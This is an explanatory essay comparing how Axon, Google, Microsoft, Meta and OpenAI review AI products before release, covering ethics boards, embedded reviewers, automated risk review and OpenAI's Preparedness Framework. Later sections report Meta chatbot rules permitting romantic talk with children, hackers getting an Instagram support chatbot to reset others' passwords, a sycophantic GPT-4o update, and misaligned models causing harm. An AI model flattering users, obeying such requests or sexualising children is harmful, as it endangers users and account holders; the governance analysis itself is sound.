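| Responsibilities | Review projects and plans against the AI principles | Advise on AI products, preferably at an early stage |
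| Legal form | Outside advisers to the company | Outside advisers, with a written set of commitments from Axon |
| Membership | Google chose all eight | Axon chose the first members; the board suggested and ratified later ones |
| Binding force | None | None |
| Resources | No pay; four meetings planned | $5,000 a year and $5,000 per full meeting; two meetings a year; support staff |

Neither board could bind its company, so binding power doesn't explain why one had some influence and the other had none. Support staff made a practical difference at Axon. The Policing Project, which received $20,000 from the company towards its costs, drafted agendas, prepared material and reviewed Axon's presentations in advance. The effect of the members' pay is more debatable. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board. But a member who attended both meetings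 earned $15,000 a year, an amount a law professor can afford to lose, and nine of the twelve members gave it up.

A company that wants its board's decisions to be legally binding can set the board up as a separate body and sign a contract with it. Meta has done something close to this with its Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the company that runs the board. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI ethics board that could make binding decisions. The Oversight Board's power covers content moderation and does not extend to vetoing new products.

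Even a contract that makes a board's decisions binding can't guarantee that the company will follow them, because the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is having to pay for the breach. Suppose Axon had agreed to pay $1 million if it announced a weapon without consulting its board. Smith could still have made the announcement and paid if he thought it was worth $5 million. To deter him, the penalty would have had to exceed what Axon hoped to gain, and few companies would agree to that for a product they might want very much.

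A board's responsibilities also determine which business decisions it sees. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could advise a company's directors on research priorities, partnerships, fundraising and mergers. Axon had invited its board to comment on AI and policing technologies. After the board collapsed, the company bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Even if the board had still existed, its role advising on products would not have given it a say in that purchase.

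### What outsiders add, and what they miss

Axon's record is the best argument for a separate board. The majority's main objection to the drone concerned the police forces that would buy it, a problem that testing the device would not have revealed. Board members who had spent their careers studying or working with the police could see it. They could also resign publicly without losing their main income, which an Axon engineer could not easily do.

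The public also benefited, because the board's members learned what Axon was thinking of building. They had to keep unreleased products secret, but they could use what they knew to suggest laws and warn about harms. After Axon announced the drone, they published their reasons and all of their proposed safeguards for legislators and rival companies to use, something that rarely comes out of a review by employees.

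Outside members can also make a company's decisions seem more legitimate, but only if the public trusts those members. Google's council lost that trust within days. Axon had invited several people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join its board, but most refused. Critics published an open letter about the board's composition and working principles.

The usual objection to an outside board is that it hears about developments late and sees little. The charge of lateness was only partly true at Axon, where the board learned of ION early. The charge of seeing little is harder to answer, because the members found that they could not examine every product and received only short briefings on a new Taser and a new body camera. They also depended on what the company told them. Axon seems to have been open with its board, but Schuett and colleagues note that a company can withhold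 information from outsiders, delay it or bury it in long documents. Distance from the company makes outside reviewers independent, but it also tends to leave them less well informed.

Some proposals try to avoid this problem by giving a partly external board a role in business decisions. Candelon and colleagues recommend a committee of insiders and outsiders that can veto any AI project and tell the public whether the company followed its advice. In *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, Drukarch and Viktorova recommend that independent reviewers start when a project is still an idea, and that the company tie approvals, budgets and timelines to their conclusions. Under rules like these, Axon could not have announced the drones without going back to the board. But neither proposal includes an example of a company that gave up a profitable product because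 of such a committee. Candelon and colleagues also want a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair their committee, and an executive has much more to lose by vetoing a project than an outside academic does.

In 2019, Axon's ethics board told the company that no board could examine every product. It asked Axon to write checklists and procedures that engineers and product managers could use from a product's conception, without waiting for the next board meeting.

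## Ethics staff inside product teams: Microsoft

Microsoft has a routine close to the one Axon's board asked for. Its engineers answer questions about possible harms when they start planning an AI product, and reviewers must approve the answers before development begins. Staff inside the product groups do much of the daily work. Microsoft also had a team called Ethics and Society, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles. It closed that team in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, and said other staff were carrying on the work.

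### From a form to an escalation

Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules for building AI, called the Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), each group has a vice president accountable for following the rules and a division lead who runs the process. "Champions" inside the divisions help their colleagues meet the requirements. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. A board committee receives regular reports.

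Under the version of the Standard that Microsoft (2022) published, a review begins when a product team fills in an impact assessment, a document on how the system could affect people, organisations and society. The team typically does this while it is still defining what the product is for. Reviewers must approve the document before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each new stage of release. This is an embedded review with an early approval gate, so a refusal would waste little work. But each part of the company identifies the reviewers through its own compliance process, so they may be close colleagues of the people they review.

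Some products need a further review by the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft calls these "sensitive uses", and a product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras that recognise people in public spaces could

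Microsoft's undated training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one such case, in which an employee submitted three proposed uses of face recognition. A champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved, assessed the likely effects and looked for earlier decisions on similar systems. Under the page's process, a champion who finds no precedent or needs more expertise takes the case to a working group of the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. The 2025 report describes a more permanent arrangement, in which a Sensitive Uses team with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science advises the product team directly, and a panel of specialists from across the company adds expertise. Microsoft still lists Aether among the groups that help it identify and manage risks.

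The number of cases has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024. In the twelve months to June 2026 they submitted nearly 2,500, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the same period, out of about 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the 450 involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers.

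To cope with these numbers, Microsoft now asks employees a few factual questions about each product and uses the answers to identify the relevant requirements automatically. This leaves the experts more time for difficult cases, but the product team's own answers now help determine how closely others examine the product. A team that doesn't realise its chatbot will attract people in distress may answer honestly and still end up with too light a review. Microsoft has added quality checks to the process, which may catch some of these mistakes.

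### What reviewers have required

The Sensitive Uses team can impose requirements that go beyond the Standard. It did so for Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft might mention something the radiologist had not found, or omit where in the body a finding was. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team turned the feature off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them. More than 100 radiologists then tried the feature on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. The rest, more than a quarter, needed substantial changes or were unusable, which suggests that requiring a signature was sensible.

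The team also reviewed Copilot Voice, which used GPT-4o's audio abilities, before its release in October 2024. One risk was that the model might imitate a real person's voice. The developers added a check that blocks the output if it strays too far from the voices a user can choose. In 2026 a review covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. The product team made it ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

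These are real changes to products, and Google's council never had the chance to make any like them. But Microsoft chose the examples, and all three products reached customers. Refusals are harder to find. In 2023 Microsoft said it had declined to build or deploy some AI applications, including real-time face recognition for a police department in California, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The 2026 report sorts the 450 sensitive cases by technology and industry, but not by outcome. Reviewers handling nine cases a week could often be stopping or reshaping products, or they could mostly be approving them with a few additions. Outsiders would learn much more from a count of refusals, delays and major changes than from the total.

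The written rules also leave room for a product to go ahead after a poor result. Under the 2022 Standard, a team sets its own release criteria, such as how reliably a human operator can notice and correct the system's mistakes. If a near-final version misses these criteria, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For a sensitive use, it must also consult the Office of Responsible AI. This provision doesn't require the team to delay the launch. A reviewer could insist on a delay as part of the plan, but a product manager could propose launching on time and fixing the problem later. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so this rule may have changed.

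Some of Microsoft's limits are firmer. Its rules forbid it to deploy third-party AI products for certain "restricted uses". Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company will pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI.

### The Ethics and Society team

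The Ethics and Society team worked mainly by advising and persuading. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the fullest account of the team and draws on current and former employees and a recording of a meeting. At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former member recalled that people would read the company's principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. The team also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product might harm people.

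In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E system. Testers found that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that the tool could hurt artists and damage Microsoft's brand. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale whenever someone searched for their name.

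Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes, but it is hard to judge how much the memo achieved without knowing what those changes were. The team had found the problem before the public did and proposed specific remedies, but someone else decided which of them to adopt.

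Microsoft cut the team to about seven people that month. John Montgomery, a vice president in charge of AI, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were putting a lot of pressure on him to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures would remain the same.

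He also denied that the team was going away, saying it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside the product teams. This is the usual argument for embedded review, and here a manager used it to explain why a central team should shrink. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members joined a video call with Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

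Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, repeated the company's praise for the team's "trailblazing work" but thought the layoffs were a bad sign. Platformer counted three other groups at Microsoft that still worked on responsible AI.

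The later growth in reviews supports Microsoft's claim that the work didn't stop. But the champions and the Sensitive Uses team do a somewhat different job from Ethics and Society, the closed team, which looked for problems that had no category yet. Their process works best when a product matches an existing written category. The three tests for a sensitive use concern life opportunities, injury and human rights, and a painter who loses commissions to a machine that copies her style fits none of them neatly. Microsoft rebuilt part of Ethics and Society's function in 2025, when the Office of Responsible AI started a programme to examine new abilities, such as memory that lasts between conversations, before the company has a formal policy on them.

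Microsoft was in a hurry partly because of the money at stake. When it relaunched Bing with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. By March 2023 it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, according to Platformer. With so much already committed, ethics reviewers were left to decide how a product should use the models, and rarely whether it should use them at all.

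### Working by persuasion

Four interview studies suggest that Ethics and Society's position was common. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley who handled ethics for their companies. These "ethics owners" had to fit their work to the industry's beliefs that talented engineers can be trusted to sort things out, that technology can fix social problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. Objections that went against those beliefs were hard even to raise as business matters.

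In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners how their organisations handled responsible AI and what they would like to see instead. The practitioners described unclear accountability and incentives that conflicted with the work. Their companies often acted only in response to outside pressure.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) is the study most relevant to Microsoft. It also used interviews with technology workers, and found three main obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. As a result, people who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds. Montgomery's meeting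 involved two of these obstacles, a rush to launch and a reorganisation.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, studied how ethics staff win arguments when they have little authority over a product. The staff tend to present ethical concerns as matters of regulation or product quality, because product managers already care about both. The Bing memo took a similar approach by warning of damage to Microsoft's brand. The tactic often works, but it leaves out concerns that involve neither regulation nor product quality. The case for blocking artists' names would have been easier to make if a court had already ruled against a similar tool.

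All four studies rely on small samples of people who agreed to talk. They are good at explaining how ethics staff lose arguments, but they can't show how often it happens. People who had just been overruled may also have been keener to give an interview than people whose companies took their advice. The first two studies are partly out of date because they predate ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act. When Microsoft rewrote its Standard, it analysed more than 100 laws and proposed laws. A champion in 2026 can often cite a legal requirement for changes that an ethics owner in 2019 usually had to defend on moral grounds.

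The interviews and the Bing memo both suggest that staff without a mandate depend on persuading product managers. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, by contrast, can issue requirements. The evidence is more mixed on whether staff without a mandate also bear the career risk. The interviews suggest they do, but most of Microsoft's Ethics and Society staff moved to other jobs in the company, and Platformer does not report anyone losing a job over a particular objection. The last seven lost their team because its kind of work had become less important to the company's leaders, which could happen even to employees who never annoyed a product manager.

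A mandate doesn't remove the career risk, and may increase it. A champion might value preventing a serious fault at 10, on some scale of her own, and expect to lose 3 in goodwill and chances of promotion by objecting. If the product manager gives way to one objection in five, speaking up is worth only 2 to her, so she keeps quiet. If the product can't launch without her signature and she gets her way nine times in ten, speaking up is worth 9, and she objects if she still expects to lose only 3. But a refusal that delays a launch will annoy people far more than advice they can ignore, and if she expects to lose 10 by refusing, she signs.

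These invented numbers show why a company that lets its reviewers stop a launch also has to protect them when they do. Microsoft has an anonymous channel for concerns and recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. These measures help employees who want to report a problem anonymously, but they do less for a champion who refuses a launch under her own name.

### Close to the product and on its payroll

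The best argument for Microsoft's approach is that reviewers can do more when they are close to the work. Microsoft's staff review thousands of cases a year, far more than a board like Axon's could, and they can suggest a different design while the engineers are still choosing one. A reviewer who knows the code may also notice that a safeguard won't work, which an outsider who sees only slides would probably miss. A board of eleven academics and police experts would be unlikely to work out how far an artificial voice may drift before the software should block it.

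This arrangement makes reviewers less independent. A champion works in the division whose products she helps to review, and the vice president who answers for that division's compliance may also want its products out on time. Scott co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI, and he is one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure to move fast. That might be an advantage, since an executive who wants both speed and safety can quickly delay a launch. But a reviewer who takes a complaint to the top may have to make it to the person who set the deadline.

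Microsoft separates testers from developers for the models and products it designates as high risk. Its AI Red Team is independent of the product teams and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. According to Microsoft, the developers of lower-risk models and products generally do this testing themselves, and others review the results before launch. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce experts, provided that the company judges the risk correctly.

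Aviation has much longer experience with reviewers who work for the company they review. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some of Boeing's own engineers check, on its behalf, that the company's aircraft meet safety rules. They know the designs far better than a small government office could, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal survey, some of these engineers reported undue pressure, and a US House of Representatives committee highlighted the survey in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes. The survey recorded what engineers felt, so it can't show how many of their decisions the pressure changed, and aircraft certification differs from software review in many ways. Still, some of these engineers felt pressure even with formal authority from a regulator, while Microsoft's champions rely only on company rules that Microsoft can change.

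## Required review of every product change: Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has less freedom than Microsoft to change its review rules. Since 2020 a US government order has required it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. The order lets Meta decide how to do this, and in 2025 the company began to automate most of its product reviews. In August of that year Reuters revealed that Meta's chatbot rules, which lawyers, engineers and the company's chief ethicist had approved, allowed romantic conversations with children.

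### What the order requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, first placed Facebook (now Meta) under a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The case led to a $5 billion penalty (Appel 2023, *Compliance Week*) and to stricter terms in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

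Meta must review any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares personal information. Before launch, the company must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. It must also record whether the review ended in approval, approval with conditions, or rejection.

Meta must write a longer report for riskier changes, which include completely new products, products directed at minors, and anything that involves health, financial or biometric information. The report must list every known safeguard that the company decided not to use and explain why. Each quarter these reports go to the chief executive and an outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for copies.

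The order also gives some of the people involved protections that Microsoft's champions lack. Meta can remove the assessor, or remove its chief privacy officer for product from his compliance role, only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. The assessor's findings may not rest mainly on what managers say. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify compliance himself, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC's summary of the settlement.

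These protections have produced at least one result. Appel reported that the FTC alleged new violations in May 2023 after an independent assessor found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme.

The order's requirements for product reviews leave Meta a lot of discretion. They don't require a person to carry out the review, and Meta must adjust its programme when more efficient methods appear. Meta must record a rejection, but the order doesn't expressly forbid a launch afterwards. The requirements also cover only personal information, so they do little to limit what a chatbot may tell a child.

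### The questionnaire

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviews, which were embedded in product development. Reviewers had to approve an update before it went out to users, and they also considered questions outside the order, such as whether a feature might harm minors or spread falsehoods.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments, based on internal documents obtained by NPR, the US public radio network. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default.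 According to the documents, the product team decides whether to request a human review.

Several current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He saw room for some automation but thought too much would make the reviews worse. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outsiders examine each of Meta's launches closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

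Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time. She added that people should also check the system.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation in some sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. These statements don't necessarily conflict, since a minor change to a teenager's account settings can be low-risk even though youth safety is a sensitive subject, but that depends on who decides which changes are minor.

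Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, rejected NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the software applied rules that people had written in advance, such as requirements for deleting data. Youth protection and AI governance would be among the first areas to use it. If the system flagged an issue, or the rules did not cover one, the case would go to a person.

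NPR's and Sherman's accounts are closer than they sound. If Sherman is right, people make the decisions, but for a whole class of products before seeing the particular one. The more important difference is that the product team sends difficult cases to an expert in NPR's account, while the system does so in Sherman's. Sherman's version is safer because a team in a hurry can't decline the extra review. But the system still relies on the team's own answers, as Microsoft's does.

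Users in the European Union may notice less difference. An internal announcement said Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. The EU's stricter rules for online platforms may explain the exception.

### Fewer reviewers, and no figures on the results

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a *New York Times* report. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks ("integrity" is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods). The cuts also affected the managers of product risk programmes, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. The FTC's order makes it hard for Meta to remove its chief privacy officer,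 Michel Protti, but does not stop him from cutting the staff who do the reviews.

Protti told employees that the more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review new or high risks. A later audit can improve the rules for the next product, but it is weaker than an approval gate because the audited product may already have reached millions of people.

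By March 2026 Meta had expanded its privacy review into a Risk Review that also covers safety and security. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases AI does the first pass and experts check its accuracy. The software fills in forms, points out the relevant requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta aims to make manual work "the fallback" rather than the default.

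Finding problems before the code is finished is a real advantage. Protti also claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures. It would help to know how often auditors overturn an automated decision, and how many serious problems turn up in products the system had rated low-risk. The outside assessor is better placed than the public to find out, because Meta must send the assessor a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter.

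In the spring of 2026, hackers found that an AI support chatbot would reset the password of someone else's Instagram account if asked. This security failure could be read as evidence against the new review system. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, reported from internal documents that the hackers had broken into 20,000 of those accounts. Meta's official notice gave a maximum of 20,225 over nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*.

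Meta said that some of its "back-end checks" had failed and that the AI agent itself was not to blame. Isaac and Tan do not report how the company reviewed the tool before launch, so we can't conclude from the incident that automated review let the flaw through. Human reviewers might have missed it too. Meta also credited its automated support with a 30% increase over a year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts, and a fair assessment would have to count that benefit. After the attack, the company paused one experiment and left all its other products running.

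### Chatbot rules that people approved

Meta's chatbot rules are a reason to doubt that people always make better decisions than automated systems, as critics of automation tend to assume. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and told staff and contractors what to accept when building and training the company's chatbots, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carried the Reuters report. Global News, citing the same Reuters report, said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

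Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The rules also let chatbots give false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. PC Gamer reported that Meta did not comment on a rule that allowed statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race.

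Meta's reviewers approved a standard that the company disowned as soon as a journalist asked about it, even though the review was well placed by the usual criteria. The approvals covered the standards that staff used while building the chatbots, and engineers took part alongside lawyers and policy staff. In this respect Meta did better than OpenAI, which began testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks after it had chosen a launch date.

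The approvers may have read the passage and accepted it, or they may have signed a document of more than 200 pages without reading every example. Meta's description of the examples as errors fits the second explanation better. The rule itself gives some support to the first, because it separates romantic talk from descriptions of sexual acts, and somebody presumably drew that distinction on purpose. If the approvers missed the passage, a closer reading would have helped, but if they accepted it, Meta needed different approvers, such as child-protection specialists with the authority to refuse.

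In response to the Reuters report, Senator Markey's office wrote to Meta, calling the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable" and pointing out that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, used the episode to argue that risk assessments should not be automated because AI cannot make up for flawed policies.

People wrote and approved the chatbot rules, so the episode is weak evidence that human reviewers are better than software. EPIC's point about flawed policies is stronger. Suppose human reviewers judge 1,000 product changes separately and get 2% of them wrong. That makes 20 mistakes, probably of different kinds, and a colleague may notice some of them. Now suppose software applies one wrong rule to the 50 changes that the rule covers. It gets all 50 wrong in the same way, and an auditor who only checks whether the software followed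 the rule will find no mistakes.

Automation therefore makes it more important to get the written standards right. A company that no longer pays experts to review every product could ask some of them to challenge the standards instead. It could also show the standards to outsiders. Reuters found the problem by reading the document, and a board like Axon's could have done the same under a confidentiality agreement before any child used the chatbots.

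### Which cases reach an expert

No company can have experts study tens of thousands of product changes a year in depth. Meta's critics are right that quick automated reviews miss problems, but tired reviewers with a hundred forms to read miss them too. In practice, a company can either review every change briefly or have people or software select a few for close study.

In a hypothetical example, a company makes 30,000 product changes a year, and 300 of them contain a serious problem. If its experts hurry through all 30,000, they find 30% of the problems, or 90. If they instead study only 3,000 changes properly, they find 90% of the problems in those, and an automated check finds 10% of the problems in the other 27,000. The total number of problems found then depends on how many of the 300 the company's sorting rule sends to the experts.

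| Share of problem cases sent to experts | Experts find | Automated check finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 216 | 6 | 222 |
| 50% | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| 10% | 27 | 27 | 54 |

If the company chose 3,000 cases at random, the experts would see about 10% of the problems, and the company would do worse than before. Sorting cases by a rule works better than a hurried look at every case once the rule sends the experts more than a quarter of the problems. With these numbers, Meta's plan could easily be an improvement, even though nine in ten changes never reach an expert.

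The table also shows that a small improvement to the rule can help more than making the experts perfect. If the rule sends the experts half of the problem cases, making them perfect would raise the total from 150 to 165, while sending them 60% of the cases would raise it to 174. A company that hires excellent reviewers but leaves the questionnaire to a junior product manager has prioritized the less useful improvement.

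A company can test its sorting rule by having experts study a random sample of the changes rated low-risk as thoroughly as they study high-risk ones. The sample has to be fairly large. In the middle row of the table, 150 problems remain among the 27,000 changes that the experts never see, so a sample of 500 would contain about three. A sample of 50 would probably contain none, and managers might wrongly conclude that the rule worked.

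Asking about facts can also make sorting more reliable. A product team may misjudge how dangerous its feature is, but it is less likely to be wrong about whether the feature uses health data. The FTC's order relies on such facts when it requires a full written report for certain subjects, whatever the team thinks of the risk. The wording of each question still matters. The order's list includes products "directed to minors", and a team building a general chatbot could truthfully answer that its product is not. Yet Meta's chatbot rules contained examples of conversations with children. It would have been harder to answer no to a question about whether children were likely to use the product.

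## Who approves a release at OpenAI: from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

At Meta, a product team's answers to a questionnaire help decide whether an expert reviews its product. OpenAI's first formal release review, by a board it shared with Microsoft, had a similar problem because a model could reach the public without the board seeing it. Now an advisory group assesses OpenAI's most capable models, the chief executive decides whether to release them, and a committee of the company's nonprofit parent can halt a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, though the public knows little about who made that decision.

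### The board shared with Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could be the first to release a new model to the public. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed the tests included the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in some answers from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It added that the tests were small and that the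 board had approved them later.

The small scale counts in Microsoft's favour, since a model can do less damage among a few users than among millions. But those users were members of the public, and an approval that arrives after a test can't prevent harm during it. OpenAI's directors were also slow to find out. According to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, the independent directors learned of the missed approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

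The joint board came up again in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about a false claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from the board's review. Accounts differ on which model this was. Hagey's book, published before the trial, is the most specific. She wrote that Altman told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review, and that the company's top lawyer did not confirm this when Murati asked him. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, in November 2023, about a year after the tests in India. GPT-4 Turbo is therefore most likely the model in question, although a book based on interviews is not evidence of what the witnesses said in court.

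The evidence on Altman's side is less direct. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, and he returned within days. The company had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode and published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had lost trust in Altman, and worries about product safety were not the reason for the firing. Altman could still have made a false statement about one model, which could itself damage trust, or he and his lawyers could have honestly misunderstood each other.

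A false claim that a model is exempt from review does the same damage whether it is a lie or a mistake. If the person who wants to launch the model can also report that it is exempt, the reviewers may never see it. In Hagey's account, the error came to light only because Murati checked with the lawyer. Letting only the reviewers grant exemptions would make such checks unnecessary.

### From a test result to a launch

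OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule of this kind. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

If OpenAI wants to release a model that may be very good at hacking, staff run the automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level, that it hasn't, or that it needs slower and deeper tests. The group uses the warning levels that OpenAI set in advance, but these don't decide the outcome alone because the group also considers how far it can trust the tests.

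If the model has reached the High level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out each way the launch could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. To show that it has guarded against criminals, for example, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses to help them even when they try to trick it, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. For monitoring, OpenAI could have people pose as criminals and count how many accounts they open undetected.

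The report also has to cover the risk that a misaligned model causes harm even when no criminal is using it. OpenAI could argue here that the model reliably follows instructions, or that it can't access anything it could damage.

After reading the report, the group recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which a member could read as sensible advice to fix the fault or as a hint that a long delay would be unwelcome. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or his designee, who can reject it.

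Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the group makes a recommendation. A chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore accept the risk in one case or change the rule for every case. Neither would be entirely secret within the company, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations.

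The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. The company must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

In an invented example, OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival launches a similar model that blocks only 60%. Criminals can already use the rival's model, so OpenAI may add little danger by lowering its rate to 80%. But if the rival has the same rule and a third company launches a model that blocks 30%, the rival could then drop to 40% and OpenAI to 50%. Each reduction may look harmless by itself, so OpenAI would have to compare the overall risk with the risk before the first reduction.

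The procedure covers only three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Flattery that harms vulnerable users one at a time would probably not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, so the Safety Advisory Group might never have seen that update even if everyone had followed the rules.

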